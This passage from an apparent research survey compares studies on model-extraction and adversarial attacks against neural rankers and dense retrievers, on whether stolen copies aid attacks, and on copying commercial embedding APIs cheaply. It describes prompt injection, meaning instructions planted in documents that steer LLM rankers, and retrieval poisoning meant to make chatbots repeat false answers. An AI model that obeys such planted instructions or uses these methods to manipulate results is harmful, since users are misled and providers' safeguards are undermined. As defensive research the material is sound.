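|---|---|---|
| Copy of MiniLM | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| Copy of BERT-Large | 68.4% | 71.3% |

The top-ten results from the copy of MiniLM overlapped with MiniLM's by 8.6 percentage points more than those from the copy of BERT-Large did. In the same comparison for BERT-Large, its own copy had an advantage of only 2.7 points, or about a quarter of a passage in each top ten. The copy of BERT-Large had therefore learned a good deal about ranking but little that was specific to BERT-Large.

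An overlap of 77% is not good evidence that a ranker is a copy, because independently trained rankers can overlap almost as much. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of BERT-base ranker on MS MARCO's relevance labels, without either target's outputs, and report an overlap of 75.3%. They describe this figure in two incompatible ways, as the ranker's overlap with BERT-Large and as the overlap between two such rankers trained from different random starts. If the first description is right, the independent ranker overlapped with BERT-Large more than BERT-Large's own copy did. If the second is right, two independent rankers overlapped almost as much as MiniLM and its copy.

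An attacker could save some effort without losing much agreement with the original ranker. When the copy skipped the training stage on Natural Questions, its overlap with MiniLM fell to between 71% and 73%. When it learned only from pairs within the top 29 results, overlap was 74.0%. Collecting about 1,000 pairs per query instead of 400 did not improve overlap, which was 74.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the additional pairs were too easy.

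The copies were also good rankers. On TREC DL 2019, the copy of MiniLM scored 71.3 on nDCG@10, compared with 74.3 for MiniLM. On the 6,980 MS MARCO queries, the copy of BERT-Large scored 36.2 on MRR@10, beating a BERT-base ranker trained on human labels, which scored 35.2. Liu and colleagues credit distillation for this, but the copy had trained on the target's rankings for those queries, which may have raised its score.

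### Attacks on the two originals

For each of 100 TREC DL 2019 queries, Liu and colleagues took the five passages that the target ranked lowest out of 1,000. They used the copy's gradients to choose six words to put in front of each passage, aiming to push its score above those of the top results. The search also favoured words that read fluently and that could plausibly continue the passage, even though they went in front of it.

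For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", MiniLM ranked a passage about the French and Indian War 998th. Adding "is known as torvolf" to the start of the passage raised it to 65th. The invented word "torvolf" resembles the misspelt name "pavolf", so the edit looks partly like disguised keyword repetition, which would probably raise the passage on many rankers.

If all the attacks worked like that, the choice of surrogate would hardly matter. Against MiniLM it mattered a great deal.

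| Attack designed on | Passages lifted into MiniLM's top 50 |
|---|---|
| Copy of MiniLM | 10.2% |
| Copy of BERT-Large | 3.8% |
| Independently trained BERT ranker | 2.4% |

With 500 passages, these figures correspond to 51, 19 and 12 successes. Teacher-specific transfer is 10.2 − 2.4 = 7.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points if each passage counts as a separate trial. The true margin is somewhat wider because passages attacked for the same query are likely to succeed or fail together.

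Copying accounts for a larger share of the transfer here than in most of the image experiments. In Ojha and colleagues' tests, an independent student accounted for most of the transfer, but here the independent ranker accounts for less than a quarter. The standard of success may explain part of the difference. Moving a passage from the bottom of 1,000 results to the top 50 takes a large change in score, and attacks built on a surrogate will seldom achieve it if the surrogate's gradients align poorly with the target's.

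The independent ranker was a reasonable control because it had the same architecture as the copy and almost the same nDCG@10 on TREC DL 2019 (71.4 against 71.3). But it had learned from human labels, while the copy had learned to make fine distinctions among highly ranked passages, which might make any ranker a better surrogate. The copy of BERT-Large helps to rule this out, because it had the same training as MiniLM's copy but a different teacher, and it reached only 3.8%.

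BERT-Large gives a different result. Its own copy lifted 14.4% of passages into its top 50, and the copy of MiniLM lifted 13.2%. The gap of 1.2 points is well within the margin of error, which is about 4 points. Liu and colleagues report several other measures for the same attacks:

| Target | Attack designed on | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 500 | Any rise | Average climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
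| MiniLM | Its own copy | 4.6% | 15.2% | 39.2% | 92.2% | 373 places |
| MiniLM | Copy of BERT-Large | 0.6% | 6.0% | 26.6% | 92.8% | 269 places |
| BERT-Large | Its own copy | 7.2% | 21.6% | 44.6% | 93.8% | 417 places |
| BERT-Large | Copy of MiniLM | 7.0% | 19.4% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 316 places |

In the top 20 and top 100, the matched copy again has a clear advantage against MiniLM and almost none against BERT-Large. Further down the list, it helps against both. On average, pages climb about 100 places more with the matched copy, whichever model is the target. So the copy of BERT-Large carried some information about its teacher's weaknesses, but that information seldom determined whether a page ranked high enough that people might see it.

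The column for any rise is much less informative, because a passage that starts in the last five places can hardly fall, so almost any change in its score tends to look like a success. HotFlip, an older attack, raised 75% of passages on MiniLM, by an average of 12 places. The 47.2% in the last row is also hard to explain, since HotFlip raised 88% of passages on BERT-Large using the same copy. When only the fluency term was dropped from the attack on BERT-Large's own copy, the share of passages raised fell from 93.8% to 66.2%, yet dropping both terms gave 95.6%.

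Both copies were tried on both targets, so the effect of matching copy to target can be separated from the effects of one copy being a better surrogate overall or one target being easier to fool. The matched copies lifted an average of (10.2 + 14.4)/2 = 12.3% of passages into the top 50, and the mismatched ones lifted (3.8 + 13.2)/2 = 8.5%. Matching therefore added 3.8 points on average, with a margin of error of almost 3 points. This is reasonable evidence for some teacher-specific transfer, nearly all of it on MiniLM.

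BERT-Large may show so little because its copy was hardly specific to it, as the top-ten overlaps suggest. BERT-Large also seems easier to fool than MiniLM. The attack put 15.6% of passages into the top 50 of MiniLM's copy and 14.2% into the top 50 of BERT-Large's copy. About two thirds of that success carried over to MiniLM itself, and all of it to BERT-Large.

Another result in the paper supports this. Liu and colleagues ran an earlier attack, which generates short misleading texts called semantic collisions, on a different independent BERT ranker. The most natural-sounding version put only 1.4% of passages into the top 50 of the ranker it was designed on, but 6.4% into BERT-Large's. They conclude from the weak transfer of these collisions that attackers need a copy. However, the comparison changes both the attack method and the surrogate, so it can't show which was responsible. The proper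 control for BERT-Large would have been to run their own attack from an independent ranker, which they did not do.

### Weak points of the experiment

All the attack results come from one test set, whose queries resemble those used to train both the targets and the copies. Each target had only one copy, and the main comparison used only one independent ranker. A second copy of MiniLM, trained from a different random start, might have lifted noticeably more or less than 10.2%.

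MiniLM is an unusual target because its developers distilled it from a larger language model before others trained it to rank. Distillation may smooth a model or make it behave more like other transformers, so a thief who copied a ranker built differently might get a different result. The only other target was BERT-Large, so we can't tell which of the two results is typical.

The six chosen words were far less effective than keyword stuffing. Putting the query in front of the passage, which requires no copy of the ranker, lifted 81.8% of passages into MiniLM's top 50 and 83.8% into BERT-Large's. But the attack designed on a copy is harder to notice. Liu and colleagues ran a spam detector, based on word frequencies, on 50 edits of each kind. At one threshold it flagged 80% of the inserted queries and 14% of the chosen edits. At a stricter threshold it flagged 98% and 86%, so the advantage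 depends on how many innocent pages a search engine's operators are willing to flag. Three human judges accepted 70% of the chosen edits as normal and 10% of the inserted queries.

According to the paper's results table, the full attack lifted 15.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 100. The paper's text overstates this as 20.4%, which is the table's figure for a variant without the fluency term. Removing both terms that keep the wording natural raised the share to 33.4%, but human judges accepted only 12% of those edits as normal.

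### Checking every edit against the target

A copy matters less if the attacker can also test edits on the original ranker. In PRADA, Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT reranker by replacing words with synonyms. They built their copy from pretrained BERT and, for each query, trained it to treat the target's top result as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, ignoring the order of those 99.

PRADA used the copy's gradients to find the words that most affected the score, up to 50 in a document or 20 in a short passage, and the direction in which each word's vector should move. It chose the synonym that best matched that direction, submitted the altered text to the target, and kept the swap only if the text rose in the ranking. Wu and colleagues tried the attack on nine texts for each of 200 queries, counting any rise as a success, and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

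| Version of the attack | Success on documents | Success on passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Words to change chosen at random | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Random direction instead of the copy's gradient | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| No synonym list and no check against the target | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| Random direction, no synonym list, no check | 5.8% | 10.6% |

When the attacker could check each swap, following the copy's gradient instead of a random direction added only 2 points on documents, because fifty attempts with the failures discarded will usually find something that helps. Without the checks, the gradient added 34 points, so the copy contained information about what would raise a document in the target's ranking.

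Wu and colleagues did not test an independent surrogate, so that information may not have come from copying. The copy and the target both started from the same pretrained BERT, and an ordinary BERT ranker trained on public labels might have provided equally good gradients. They also did not test a version of the attack that kept the checks but used no copy.

The checks are quick in an experiment but slow on the web, where the attacker has to publish each version of a page and wait for the search engine to process it. Repeated small changes may also look suspicious. An attacker would therefore prefer to test only on the copy, and two later attacks work this way.

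### Comparing a copy with the original

In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Yu-An Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a single edit that would raise a page's ranking for a group of related queries, such as different searches for running shoes. They copied the target, a BERT reranker, using the same method as PRADA. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to choose the edits. The rewards came from the copy's scores, so the attacker could practise without querying the target.

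They compared this attack with a white-box version. The table gives the share of documents that rose in the ranking for every query in the group. ClueWeb09 is an older collection of web pages, and its groups contain fewer queries.

| Collection | Type of edit | Using the copy | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Five words added at the start | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| MS MARCO | Up to 50 synonyms swapped | 40.1% | 40.8% |
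| ClueWeb09 | Five words added at the start | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| ClueWeb09 | Up to 50 synonyms swapped | 56.4% | 56.2% |

The white-box version was at most 1.2 points better, and it was slightly worse on ClueWeb09. The topic-oriented study concludes that the copy mimics the target well enough for attacks to transfer. However, the paper's description of the white-box test, "we directly set the surrogate model as the target", is ambiguous. The attacker may have used the target's own gradients, or the copy may have replaced the target as the model under attack. In the second case, the two columns are for attacks on different rankers.

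Even if the attacker did use the target's gradients, such a small difference doesn't show that the copy inherited the target's particular weaknesses. For a group of queries about all-inclusive resorts, the attack chose the words "all inclusive resort was" for a hotel's page, and the page's average rank improved from 98.5 to 18.3. Almost any competent ranker would respond to those words, so the attacker could probably have found them with an unrelated surrogate, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

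They did test a changing target in one experiment. The search provider retrained the target four times, each time treating any document that had risen by more than 20 places as irrelevant, and the attacker updated the copy after each round. The success rate of the five-word edits fell from 48.6% to 19.8%, while that of keywords chosen once and never changed fell from 33.9% to 9.3%. Updating the copy may have helped the attack keep more of its success, but the attacker also redesigned the edits each time.

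In a later paper, *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024), the same group combined changes to words, phrases and whole sentences. They altered up to 25 words per document, again took the rewards from a BERT-base copy, and used a language model to judge whether the text still read naturally. Two of the three rerankers they attacked were ordinary pretrained models, BERT and PROP, and PROP's pretraining was designed for search. The third, RankLLM, was a larger DeBERTa model that its developers had distilled from ChatGPT's rankings.

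The hardest documents to promote were the last five of each 100 results. On MS MARCO, the attack moved 36.9% of them into BERT's top ten, 36.0% into PROP's and 34.3% into RankLLM's. It therefore worked almost as well on RankLLM as on BERT, although a BERT-base copy differs from RankLLM in architecture and starting weights. Keyword spamming, which uses no copy, also succeeded less often on RankLLM (19.7%) than on BERT (23.6%), so RankLLM may just be somewhat harder to fool in general. By contrast, matching the copy's size to the target's made a large difference in He and colleagues' experiments on text classifiers.

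The multi-granular study suggests that distillation from a large language model makes a ranker more robust. If so, students would not always be more fragile than other models. But RankLLM also differs from BERT in size and architecture, and the study did not include an undistilled DeBERTa ranker for comparison.

This study also includes a white-box comparison, and it is again unclear what took the target's place. It reports the results only in a chart and describes the attack from the copy as competitive. Like the topic-oriented study, it had no independent surrogate.

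A more informative test changed the queries that the attacker used for copying. The main experiments trained the copy on MS MARCO queries, like those used to train the target. An outsider may not have queries that match so well, so Liu and colleagues made another copy of RankLLM using queries from Natural Questions. The copy's ranking quality, measured by MRR@10, fell by 25.7%, from 37.9 to about 28. The attack on RankLLM still worked but was weaker, by an amount the study shows only in a chart. This suggests that a better copy is a better surrogate, but a copy that ranks poorly would probably be a poor surrogate for any target.

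### Copying a dense retriever from ten results

These targets were all rerankers. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacked a dense retriever. The attacker also had less to learn from, because the retriever returned only its top ten documents for each query and the attacker had no access to the retriever's vectors.

To get around the limit, SentAttack submits each of the ten documents as a new query. Ten documents with ten results each bring in up to 100 more. The copy, a pair of BERT encoders, learns to score the original ten above these related documents and above results for unrelated queries. Its loss for a query is

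$$-\log\frac{s(D^+)}{s(D^+)+s(D_h^-)+s(D_r^-)}$$

where $s$ adds up the exponentiated similarity between the query and each document in a set. $D^+$ holds documents from the query's top ten, $D_h^-$ holds the related documents and $D_r^-$ holds the unrelated ones. The related documents are the most useful because they teach the copy where the target draws fine distinctions.

The attack joins the document it wants to promote to a whole document already relevant to the query, then swaps synonyms using the copy's gradients. Wei and colleagues did not require the result to escape notice. For each of 300 queries, they tested ten documents that started outside the top ten. Joining alone moved 15.8% of these documents into the top ten, swapping synonyms alone moved 29.8%, and the full attack moved 36.1%.

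They also varied the copying step. One version trained the copy without the related documents, and a white-box version used the target itself instead of a copy. The first two columns below are for long documents and the last is for short passages.

| Gradients taken from | Into top 10, documents | Into top 100, documents | Into top 100, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without related documents | 32.1% | 72.5% | 29.4% |
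| Full copy | 35.2% | 74.3% | 32.7% |
| The target itself | 38.8% | 77.1% | 34.5% |

The full attack reached 35.2% in this experiment and 36.1% in the main one, so differences of a point mean little. The attack did about 3 points better with the better copy than with the cruder one, and another 2 to 4 points better with full (white-box) access to the target. Copying therefore gave the attacker most of the benefit of white-box access.

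The cruder copy had still learned from the target's top ten results, so it doesn't show how well an attacker would do without copying. Wei and colleagues didn't test an independent surrogate, such as a public dense retriever trained on MS MARCO. If one also reached 32%, copying would add only a few points, whereas if it reached 15%, copying would add a lot.

Letting the attacker read a long list of results directly, without resubmitting documents, made no difference, and 36.0% of the documents reached the top ten. Shortening the list therefore doesn't necessarily deprive an attacker of information if the service accepts whole documents as queries.

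Wei and colleagues offer a proof that their attack should transfer. It assumes that for every text $x$, the target's vector $E_T(x)$ and the copy's vector $E_S(x)$ are no more than $\delta$ apart. If all the vectors have length 1, the two models' scores for any query and document differ by at most $2\delta$:

$$|s_T(q,d) - s_S(q,d)| \le 2\delta$$

An edit that raises the copy's score will then raise the target's by almost as much. The proof subtracts $2\delta$ from the gain, but a gain is the difference between two scores, each of which may be off by $2\delta$. The safe allowance is therefore $4\delta$:

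$$\Delta s_T \ge \Delta s_S - 4\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, an edit that adds 0.30 to the copy's score must add at least 0.10 to the target's. If $\delta$ is 0.10, the same edit could lower the target's score by 0.10.

The assumption is also much stronger than anything the attack can ensure. Applying the same rotation to all of a retriever's vectors leaves every score and ranking unchanged, yet it can move the vectors a long way. A copy that learns only from the target's rankings therefore need not reproduce its vectors, and may match its rankings perfectly even when $\delta$ is large. More importantly, the assumption covers adversarial documents as well as natural ones, so it presupposes that the two models treat doctored text alike, which an experiment on inheritance has to test.

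Finally, Wei and colleagues passed the documents that had fooled the retriever to a PROP reranker. With 100 long documents in the list, the documents from the main test had an average rank of 75.4, and 8.2% of them were in the top ten. A random ordering would give an average rank of about 50 and put 10% in the top ten. Only the documents that had been easiest to promote reached the top ten more often than chance, at 13.5%, though Wei and colleagues describe the attack as still effective against the reranker. The reranker mostly corrected the retriever's mistakes, so an attacker who has copied only the retriever may get a page into the candidate list but not ranked high enough for readers to see it.

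## Ranking attacks that need no copy of the target

A stolen copy of a ranker adds to the danger only if attacks designed on it work better than those anyone can make without it. The simplest attack without a copy is to put the query in front of the document, which requires no model. Other attackers have a language model write a more natural sentence, or design the attack on a public ranker and hope it transfers to the target.

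### Letting a language model write the sentence

*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) describes IDEM, an attack that uses BART, a language model that fills gaps in text, to write sentences connecting a query to a document. IDEM gives BART the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and the document, and BART fills the blank. IDEM collects up to 500 sentences of at most 12 words each, tries each one at every sentence boundary in the document, and keeps the version with the best combined score for coherence and relevance. The relevance score comes from a ranker, so IDEM needs some ranker to choose among the sentences, but not to write them.

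*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the document's own sentences. It turns a sentence into a vector, moves it in small steps towards the vector of the query or of text from the current top result, and turns the new vector back into words. It then chooses a sentence and a position much as IDEM does. The attacker can find the top result by running the query once.

For the test query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", the MiniLM reranker placed a passage about vitamins 91st. IDEM added the nonsensical sentence "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins", and the passage rose to second. Adding EMPRA's more sensible sentence moved it to first, as did adding the query itself.

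Both studies attacked the public MiniLM reranker, as *Order-Disorder* had. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, they used five passages that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th and the five it had ranked last out of 1,000. They designed each attack with several surrogates, including a copy trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries and a ranker trained on Natural Questions without any of MiniLM's outputs. The table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten. Brittle-BERT is an older attack that uses a surrogate's gradients to choose up to 12 tokens, however strange they look.

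| Attack | Ranks 51–100, using the copy | Ranks 51–100, no copy | Last five, using the copy | Last five, no copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Order-Disorder*'s attack | 30.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 43.4 | 61.5 | 17.7 |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 29.1 |
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 74.3 | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| Query in front | – | 86.9 | – | 47.8 |

IDEM and EMPRA did far better than the older attacks when the surrogate was not a copy of the target. Switching from a copy to another surrogate also hurt them less, by about 22 points on the easier passages, compared with 38 for Brittle-BERT. EMPRA's headline success rate of almost 96% comes from the version that used the copy, although Bigdeli and colleagues present the attack as independent of any surrogate.

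Putting the query in front of a passage beat both Brittle-BERT and EMPRA when they had no copy of the target, but EMPRA's passages were harder to detect. Bigdeli and colleagues ran a classifier that detects badly formed text on 32 passages of each kind. It flagged 30 of Brittle-BERT's, 17 with the query in front, 9 of EMPRA's and 7 that nobody had altered.

### What the copy was worth

Much of the copy's advantage in the table, which is more than 20 percentage points, comes from the choice of control. Bigdeli and colleagues also tried EMPRA with three public embedding models trained on other collections of questions or sentences. With these models, the attack put between 82.5% and 85.2% of the easier passages into the top ten. Compared with them, the copy's advantage is only about 10 points on the easier passages, and on the hardest passages it falls from 30 points to 17. A copy trained on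 only 200 of MiniLM's rankings reached 83.1% on the easier passages, no better than the public models.

The Natural Questions ranker served as the main control because it ranked MS MARCO passages best of the four public models, but it was the worst surrogate. The public model that ranked those passages worst, below BM25, reached 84.4%. A model's ranking quality is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for this attack.

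None of the four public models had been trained on MS MARCO, the source of both the test queries and MiniLM's training data, but an attacker could easily download one that had. The copy also had the simpler advantage of usually putting IDEM's sentences first. When Chen and colleagues used it to choose positions in the easier passages, it put 84% of the sentences at the very start, while the Natural Questions ranker put only 22% there. Transformer rerankers tend to give extra weight to the start of a text, and an attacker who knows this can always put the sentence first without learning anything from the target.

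Trying the copy's attacks on rankers it was not trained to imitate is a better test of what it learned. Bigdeli and colleagues tested the passages they had designed for MiniLM on two other public rerankers, ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. If the copy's advantage over the Natural Questions ranker came from weaknesses peculiar to MiniLM, that advantage should shrink on the other two. The table gives the advantage in percentage points for passages that initially ranked 51st to 100th.

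| Attack | MiniLM (copied) | ELECTRA (not copied) | DistilRoBERTa (not copied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Order-Disorder*'s attack | 27.9 | 26.0 | 23.1 |
| Brittle-BERT | 37.9 | 36.8 | 32.6 |
| EMPRA | 21.3 | 22.9 | 25.1 |
| Average | 29.0 | 28.6 | 26.9 |

The advantage barely shrinks, and for EMPRA it grows. IDEM shows the same pattern, with an advantage of 22.1 points on MiniLM and 25.6 on ELECTRA. On average, only one or two of the 29 points seem specific to the model the attacker copied. This result is stricter than the comparison of matched and mismatched copies in *Order-Disorder*, where matching clearly helped against one target but hardly helped against the other.

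The copy may have been a better surrogate because it had seen MS MARCO queries, or because learning from any good ranker's orderings improves a surrogate. Testing an ordinary ranker trained on MS MARCO labels would have distinguished these explanations, but neither study included one. Under either explanation, the attacker doesn't need to steal anything, because MS MARCO is public and anyone can download MiniLM and distil it.

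However, all three targets were trained on MS MARCO, which may be why they share so many weaknesses. A commercial ranker trained on a company's private search logs could have weaknesses that no public model shares.

### Training a writer against one public ranker

An attacker can also use a public ranker to teach a language model how to write attacks. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CRAFT. A language model reads the top five results for a query and proposes sentences to insert into a low-ranked passage, without answering the query directly. The public ranker, MiniLM, ranks the altered passages, and the language model revises its proposals for up to five rounds. The researchers then train a second language model on the sentences that worked best. Finally, they train it on pairs of sentences to prefer one that moved its passage into the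 top ten over one that just missed.

The only feedback is the passage's rank, which anyone using a search engine could see. It is less clear when CRAFT needs this feedback. Under the paper's threat model, the finished writer works without any ranker. But the procedure for generating attacks has the writer propose several sentences, then ranks each altered passage and keeps the best. If the researchers followed that procedure, the results on MiniLM depend partly on trial and error against the target. The results on the other rankers would still be a fair test of transfer, provided that only MiniLM's rankings were used to choose the sentences. The table gives the percentage of passages in the top ten for the stronger of two writers.

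| Ranker | MS MARCO, ranks 51–100 | MS MARCO, last five | TREC DL 2019, ranks 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1 | 23.5 | 72.3 |
| ELECTRA | 43.1 | 17.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6 | 4.6 | 53.7 |
| RankZephyr | 19.0 | 5.6 | 41.1 |

The MS MARCO figures are low because the test queries were unusually hard. Of 1,000 original queries, 125 had produced no attack good enough for the training set, and all 125 went into the test set of 200. The TREC figures are probably more typical.

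The attacks worked almost as well on the two rerankers most like MiniLM as on MiniLM itself. The last training stage raised the attacks' success rate on MiniLM from 25.6% to 44.5%. The finished attacks also reached 43.1% on ELECTRA, so little of that gain can have come from features specific to MiniLM. CRAFT was not much better than EMPRA (43.5%) on the easier MS MARCO passages, but it promoted about twice as many of the hardest ones.

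Qwen3-Embedding is a dense retriever, and RankZephyr is a seven-billion-parameter language model that reads a list of passages and writes out a new order. (The paper labels RankZephyr's results "RankLLM", after the software that runs it. The multi-granular study uses the same name for a different model, a DeBERTa ranker.) Both were harder to fool with CRAFT, and also with IDEM, EMPRA and the other stronger attacks that Bigdeli and colleagues tried. EMPRA's success rate fell from 43.5% on MiniLM to 13.5% on RankZephyr. A copy of RankZephyr might have produced better attacks on it, but the experiment did not include one.

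### Documents designed on a public retriever

Dense retrievers also share weaknesses. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used full access to Contriever, a public retriever, to design documents for 3,452 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, Qian took the top-ranked passage, changed some words while keeping its vector close to the question's, and added a sentence containing a false answer. The aim was to make a chatbot that reads search results repeat the false answer. Qian then tested the same documents on five other retrievers, including two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (2022) and Cohere's embed-v3 (2023).

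| Retriever | Documents that reached the top ten |
|---|---|
| Contriever (used for the design) | 84.6% |
| DPR | 72.8% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% |

The average for the five is 64.7%. Qian attributes DPR's high figure to its similarity to Contriever, since both represent a text as a single vector. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every token and matches each word of the query with the closest word in the document, so an edit that shifts the overall vector may help less. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cohere's model also produces a single vector and resisted the attack better than ColBERTv2 did.

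These rates are also hard to compare with those for rerankers, because every document began as a highly relevant passage. When Qian added the false answer without changing any other words, 38.2% of the documents reached Contriever's top ten, so the rewording added 46 percentage points. Qian did not run this control on the other retrievers. If the rate without rewording was also 38.2% on Cohere's model, the rewording added only 19 points there.

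The figures give a rough limit on how much stealing Cohere's model could help an attacker. A perfect copy would be as useful as direct access to the model. If direct access gave the same success rate as it did on Contriever, the attacker's success rate would rise from 57.2% to 84.6%, a gain of about 27 points. A realistic copy would give a smaller gain.

### Language models used as rankers

In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked general-purpose language models that rank products. They used the model's gradients to choose 30 tokens to add to a product's description, aiming to make the model more likely to name that product first while keeping the text natural. They shuffled the products before every trial and estimated that an unaltered product would have an average rank of 5.5. The table shows the average rank for cameras when the text was designed on Llama-3.1-8B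 and when it was designed on the ranker under attack. Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Ranker | Text designed on Llama-3.1-8B | Text designed on the ranker itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | – |

The right-hand column shows roughly how much an attacker could gain by stealing a perfect copy of the target. The gain would be about one place in the ranking on Mistral and almost nothing on DeepSeek. On Vicuna, text made for another model did better than text made for Vicuna itself. The attack sometimes produced the same stock phrases for different products, such as "stainless steel body" and "user-friendly interface", which would presumably raise a product's rank on most models.

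The attack on GPT-5.1, the only closed model in the test, apparently failed. Its average rank of 5.76 was no better than the 5.5 that Xing and colleagues expected without an attack. They call the attack partly effective because a rival method did slightly worse, at 5.95. To detect a small effect, they would have needed GPT-5.1's ranking of the same cameras with their original descriptions.

A much cruder method needs no gradients. The attacker writes an instruction into the document, telling the ranker to choose that document or to judge relevance by a new rule that favours it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of instruction in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, using models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families and GPT-4.1-mini. In each trial, a model compared two or four documents, and the researchers added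 the instruction to one that the model had not chosen before. The attack counted as a success if the model then chose that document.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, possibly because they are better at following instructions. Flan-T5 models, which resisted the attacks well, use an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the text and another writes the answer. Most of the other models use a single part for both. The two Flan-T5 models had at most three billion parameters, so they should be compared with small models of the usual design. Yin and colleagues also found that attacks with a high success rate did not always seriously damage the quality of a full ranking.

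An attacker can write one instruction and use it against many language-model rankers without copying any of them. The same instruction probably wouldn't work on a reranker like MiniLM, which never learned to follow instructions, unless the instruction's wording happened to resemble the query.

Language-model rankers could provide a natural test of inheritance because some, such as RankZephyr and the similar RankVicuna, were trained on rankings by OpenAI's GPT models. But the CRAFT experiments included RankZephyr and no GPT ranker, while Xing and colleagues and Yin and colleagues tested GPT models without RankZephyr or RankVicuna, so none of these studies tested a ranker alongside its teacher. Researchers could test for inheritance by designing attacks on RankZephyr and trying them on its GPT teacher, then repeating this with a ranker of the same size trained on human labels. They would need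 the GPT versions that produced the training data, since a newer one may have different weaknesses.

### Common and peculiar weaknesses

Most of these attacks exploit weaknesses that many rankers share. Rerankers and retrievers both give higher scores to text that resembles the query, rerankers give extra weight to the start of a document, and many language models follow instructions in the text they are supposed to judge. Other weaknesses are specific to one model and perhaps its copies. For example, a meaningless string might raise scores only on one company's ranker.

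The two kinds of weakness can't be told apart by reading the text. For the query about vitamins, Brittle-BERT added fragments such as "aanatnat" and "canva", which look like a quirk of one network, but also ordinary words such as "anyone" and "taking". Passages altered this way were produced using a copy of MiniLM, yet they reached the top ten slightly more often on ELECTRA (83.6%) than on MiniLM itself. Only a test on several independently trained rankers can show that a weakness is peculiar to one of them.

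The distinction determines whether theft is worthwhile. Let $p_{\text{copy}}$ be the success rate of the best attack that an attacker can design with a copy, and $p_{\text{free}}$ the rate of the best attack available without one. If the attacker wants to promote $N$ pages and each success is worth $v$, the copy is worth

$$N\,v\,(p_{\text{copy}} - p_{\text{free}})$$

minus the cost of making it. Common weaknesses raise both rates, so they cancel out. Suppose an advertiser has 1,000 pages and earns $20 from each one that reaches the top ten. If free attacks succeed 60% of the time and attacks from a copy 65%, the copy brings in an extra 50 pages and $1,000. If free attacks succeed only 20% of the time, the same copy brings in $9,000.

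A weakness specific to the target is also useless to a thief unless the copy inherits it. Quirks that only the copy has, such as the student's response to the invisible character in the egg example, waste the thief's effort.

### How a copy could still help

Attacks that need no copy of the target do not always succeed, and a copy might work where they fail. With the best public model as its surrogate, EMPRA put 47.6% of the hardest passages into MiniLM's top ten, compared with 64.9% using the copy. A public ranker trained on MS MARCO might close some or all of that gap. Attackers have more reason to make a copy when public surrogates fail altogether, as Llama-3.1-8B did against GPT-5.1. However, a copy would have to resemble GPT-5.1 much more closely than Llama does, and an attacker might find it easier to try a plain instruction.

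A copy could also reduce the number of queries an attacker sends to the target, since the attacker can test edits on the copy instead. But making the copy also takes queries, and the good copy of MiniLM needed rankings for 6,837 of them. PRADA checks up to 50 word changes per document against the target, so the same number of queries would cover direct checks on about 137 documents. If the service scores any text the caller submits, an attacker with only a few pages to promote would do better to test them directly. A copy is much more useful against a web search engine, where direct tests are slow.

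Depending on the attack, a copy of the target trained on few queries may work worse than no copy at all. Brittle-BERT put 33.2% of the easier passages into the top ten with a copy trained on 200 queries, and 43.4% without a copy, using the Natural Questions ranker instead. IDEM and EMPRA did better with the copy than with that ranker.

The best reason to steal a ranker may be to find subtler edits. Edits that exploit common weaknesses tend to look alike, since they restate the query or give the ranker an order, so a provider can learn to filter them out or train the ranker to ignore them. As providers do so, attacks that need no copy will work less often, and weaknesses specific to one ranker will become more useful to attackers. An attacker might then need a copy to find edits that neither a filter nor a reader would notice. But the provider's training also changes the ranker, so a copy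 made earlier could be out of date. None of these studies tested whether attacking a copy of a hardened ranker yields subtler edits than attacking a hardened public model.

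## Copying commercial retrieval services

In most of these attack studies, researchers could run the target ranker on their own machines as often as they liked. A company that sells retrieval through an API keeps its weights secret and charges for every request. But copying such a service is cheap, at least when it returns embeddings.

### Two embedding models for under $300

Tamber and colleagues copied the main embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere were selling in 2024, text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0. They took their texts from MS MARCO, dropped any passage that only repeated part of another, and set aside 500,000 texts to check progress. That left 8.7 million queries and passages for training.

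Their students were BERT-base and BERT-large, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. BERT-large produces 1,024 numbers for each text and OpenAI's model 3,072, so each student needed an extra layer, a linear map, to bring its vector to the teacher's length. Training minimised

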